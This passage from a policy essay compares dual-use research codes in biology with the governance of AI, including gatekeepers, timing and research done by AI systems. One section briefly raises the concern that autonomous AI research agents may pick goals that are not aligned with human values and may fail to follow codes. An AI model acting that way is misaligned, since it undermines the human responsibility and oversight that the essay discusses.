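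Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, go much further and apply dual-use rules to language models in general. They take seven kinds of worrying experiment that an American advisory board listed in 2007 and look for an AI counterpart to each. Some of the counterparts are strained, such as matching experiments that make a population more susceptible to disease with society's growing dependence on AI-generated text. A laboratory can measure susceptibility to a disease, but no single project makes society dependent on chatbots, so a researcher could not tell whether the category covered her work.

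Grinbaum and Adomaitis write that the original rules "failed to make a lasting impact on science", partly because biologists were supposed to consider harms that were "highly unlikely but still credible". The rules also relied on government grants, which the main developers of language models do not need. Grinbaum and Adomaitis were writing before the 2025 order that suspended 40 American projects, but that order also worked through grants. They still see symbolic and political value in treating AI research as dual-use. There may be some, but critics of codes object to this kind of reassurance.

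The analogy is closest for AI models trained on biological data, because the feared harm is the same. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, point out that the worrying abilities of these models resemble those that scientists and officials had already singled out after decades of debate about dual-use research. A code for the models' developers could reuse biology's list of concerns without adapting it.

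For AI in general, biology may be more useful as a warning than as a model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Hatz argues that an analogy can supply useful concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss and show what is unlikely to work, even though critics often object that the two technologies are too different. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the BWC to show what is unlikely to work, concluding from the secret Soviet programme that the treaty may have relied too much on countries' own reports. That lesson applies fairly directly to AI companies that assess their own compliance.

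People can also easily pick the analogy that suits their view. The history of biology includes both the 1974 moratorium, which supporters of codes can cite, and the Soviet programme, which sceptics can cite.

### What medicine had and AI lacked

The fullest argument that codes will work poorly in AI compares AI with medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and that many had settled on principles much like those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought this resemblance was falsely reassuring, because AI lacked four things that had helped the principles work in medicine: common aims, a professional history, proven methods and accountability.

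Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a formal duty to act in their patients' interests. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders. As Rappert observed, laboratory scientists in biology usually have no equivalent of the patient either. Mittelstadt found some hope in staff protests at Google, and the open letters of 2026 were much larger. The letters suggest that many AI workers share some aims, but they did not oblige anyone to act on those aims.

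Medicine also has a long history of revising its standards after failures. For example, the United States passed a law on research ethics in 1974 after the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn what harm their systems did. Biology is somewhere in between. It has had rules on recombinant DNA for fifty years, but the seminars showed that few biologists knew the history of biological weapons. AI has gained some history since 2019, including the attack on Hugging Face, but it is too early to know whether developers will change their standards in response.

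Principles need methods that turn them into decisions. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies, whereas in 2019 the methods for building ethics into software had mostly been tried in universities. Biology has long had committees that decide how to contain a microbe, but judging the risk of misuse has been difficult, as the American board's reversal over the bird-flu papers illustrates. AI companies may now have an advantage, because they can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and again after changing it. They still have to decide how much danger is acceptable, and outside experts and OpenAI did not readily agree on that in July 2026.

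Accountability has changed most since Mittelstadt wrote. In 2019 the ACM could do little more than expel a member, but the European Union and California have since passed laws that regulators or courts can enforce. These laws mainly place duties on companies, which fits Mittelstadt's advice that AI ethics should apply to organisations as well as individuals. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, much as Germany had suggested for genetic engineers in 2005.

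This is a good argument against general principles for a large and varied field, but a norm can hold without all four conditions. The molecular biologists of 1974 had no patients, no licences and hardly any history of regulating themselves, yet they kept their moratorium. Medicine meets all four conditions, and Mittelstadt acknowledges that some doctors and researchers have behaved badly anyway.

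### Where the fields differ

A code for biologists can refer to the BWC. There is no comparable ban on AI weapons, and participants in an online discussion, *Lessons for AI Governance*, disagree about whether one is possible. One thinks an "AI weapon" is too hard to define. Another replies that separating machines that choose and destroy targets from civilian AI would not be much harder than separating biological weapons from civilian biology. A third recalls that President Nixon's administration thought biological weapons militarily useless and had already given them up, so it gave up little by accepting the ban. Many governments and companies expect AI to be extremely valuable, so they would give up much more. A code is weaker without a treaty because it has to establish a norm as well as explain it.

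Codes are also weaker in AI research, at least for the largest models, because no public funder has the financial leverage over the leading AI companies that NIH had over molecular biologists after Asilomar.

Biological AI models are an exception. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, argue that reviewing these models before anyone builds them is realistic, partly because most of the developers are academics. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly recommends assessing risks and safer alternatives before the research begins and as it continues. American funders have mostly not required such reviews. The 2024 policy on dual-use research included only limited discussion of work done on computers, according to *Virologist Opinions*, and the 2026 ban exempts most of it. *Virologist Opinions* also warns that badly designed rules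 could sacrifice some of AI's benefits without much reducing the risk.

A code that governs the decision to release an AI model could achieve more than one that tells users how to behave afterwards. A supplier can refuse to make and ship a piece of DNA, but once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, as with a published description of a dangerous method. If the company keeps the model on its own computers, it can monitor its use, restrict it or withdraw it, which a journal cannot do with a printed paper.

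AI also changes faster than what most treaties regulate. Uppsala University (2026) observes that the chemical weapons treaty's 1997 inspection rules still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. AI would go through 2.5 to 10 such cycles between two BWC Review Conferences held five years apart. This is an argument for codes, because a society or company can revise them without every government's consent. But this flexibility helps only if someone revises the codes, and governments' 2005 call for regular review of biosecurity codes seems to have had little effect.

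The last difference is that almost nobody defends biological weapons, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether to worry most about discrimination, surveillance, military use or losing control of the systems. Mittelstadt adds that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide disagreements that appear only when someone has to apply the words. These disagreements weaken a code for AI in general.

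But the contrast is smaller than it first appears. The taboo against biological weapons did not settle whether Fouchier should have modified bird flu or published the result, and codes are mostly meant for decisions of that kind. A code for biological AI models would have the same taboo behind it, but it would also face the same disagreements about what research to do and publish.

### Research done by AI systems

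Codes are written for people who read them and then decide what to do, but AI systems are taking over more of the decisions. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* notes that these systems may choose research questions and hypotheses themselves, with no assurance that their choices will support human values. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* raises the concern that AI agents could unintentionally increase the risk of accidents or misuse by pursuing scientific advances in unexpected ways.

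Much of what makes a code work on people does not apply to an AI system, which has no career or licence to lose. Awareness of the code is less of a problem, because a developer can include the rules in every copy's instructions. But this does not ensure that the systems will recognise when a rule applies, or follow it.

A code for people can still establish who is responsible for the work. It could require a named scientist to approve the research question before an AI system starts, and any experiment outside the original plan. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a World Health Organization framework in which scientists, institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private organisations share responsibility throughout the research. Sharing responsibility seems right in principle, but with so many parties involved, each can assume that another has checked.

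Ethics boards may also have to handle far more proposals, many of them written by AI, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns. A committee that now spends two hours on each of 100 proposals a year would have only 12 minutes for each if it received 1,000 and had no more time. It would have to skim, turn most of them away or let another AI system sort them. All this weakens a code for individual researchers and makes rules for whoever owns and runs the AI systems more important.

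### Who could act as gatekeeper

No single body in AI has the power that funders and journals have in biology, but several have part of it.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it controls | Nearest equivalent in biology | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Staff, computers and the release of models | Funder and university combined | It judges its own products |
| Supplier of chips or computing | The means to train large models | DNA supplier | Small or copied models need much less computing |
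| Holder of sensitive data | Material for training biological models | Laboratory that stores dangerous microbes | It cannot recall data that others have copied |
| Public funder | Grants to academic developers | NIH | The largest companies do not need its money |
| Conference or journal | Publication and prestige | Journal | The work is finished, and companies need not publish it |

The AI company comes closest to filling the funder's role, since it can halt a project at any time and refuse to sell the result. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model in April because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. A rival with less money or fewer scruples might have released it.

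Suppliers of computing power are more independent of the developer, though they profit from its business. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips much as governments control the uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. This could work for the largest models, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that smaller language models have become cheap to build or adapt, and a chip supplier would hardly notice those.

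The holders of data may be the most promising gatekeepers for biological AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels of control for newly created data on pathogens. The great majority of biological data would remain open, but scientists would use the most sensitive data inside a secure system, without downloading it. The organisation running that system could require users to follow a code and could withdraw access from anyone who broke it. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that researchers still need to test which data contribute most to dangerous abilities.

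### Acting early or delaying regulation

Supporters of early codes argue that habits and investments are easier to change before they become established. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* states that "the earlier the risks are considered, the easier they can be mitigated". The scientists who gave up on mirror life, for example, did so while the goal was still distant. Hatz finds that a powerful new technology can briefly lead governments to take ambitious proposals seriously, though most of the proposals fail.

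One participant in the *Lessons for AI Governance* discussion adds that early arrangements tend to persist and are very hard to change later. This is also a reason for caution, because a weak code could persist as easily as a strong one.

Mittelstadt reports critics' charge that many AI ethics initiatives, particularly those sponsored by industry, were "virtue signalling intended to delay regulation", and finds it hard to dismiss. A company gives up nothing by signing vague principles, and doing so can improve its reputation and give lawmakers a reason to wait.

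Later events partly support both sides. The European Union and California passed AI laws after dozens of organisations had published principles, so the principles did not prevent regulation. But the White House was still collecting voluntary promises in September 2026, three years after the first set. As in biology, nobody can say whether stricter laws would have come sooner without the promises.

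The risk of delay depends a good deal on what the code contains. Lawmakers and funders can copy a code that specifies which work needs approval and who must give it, as NIH did after Asilomar, but they can enforce almost nothing in a list of values. The best opportunity for an early AI code is therefore probably in biological models, where a list of dangerous abilities already exists and public funders could make compliance a condition of grants.
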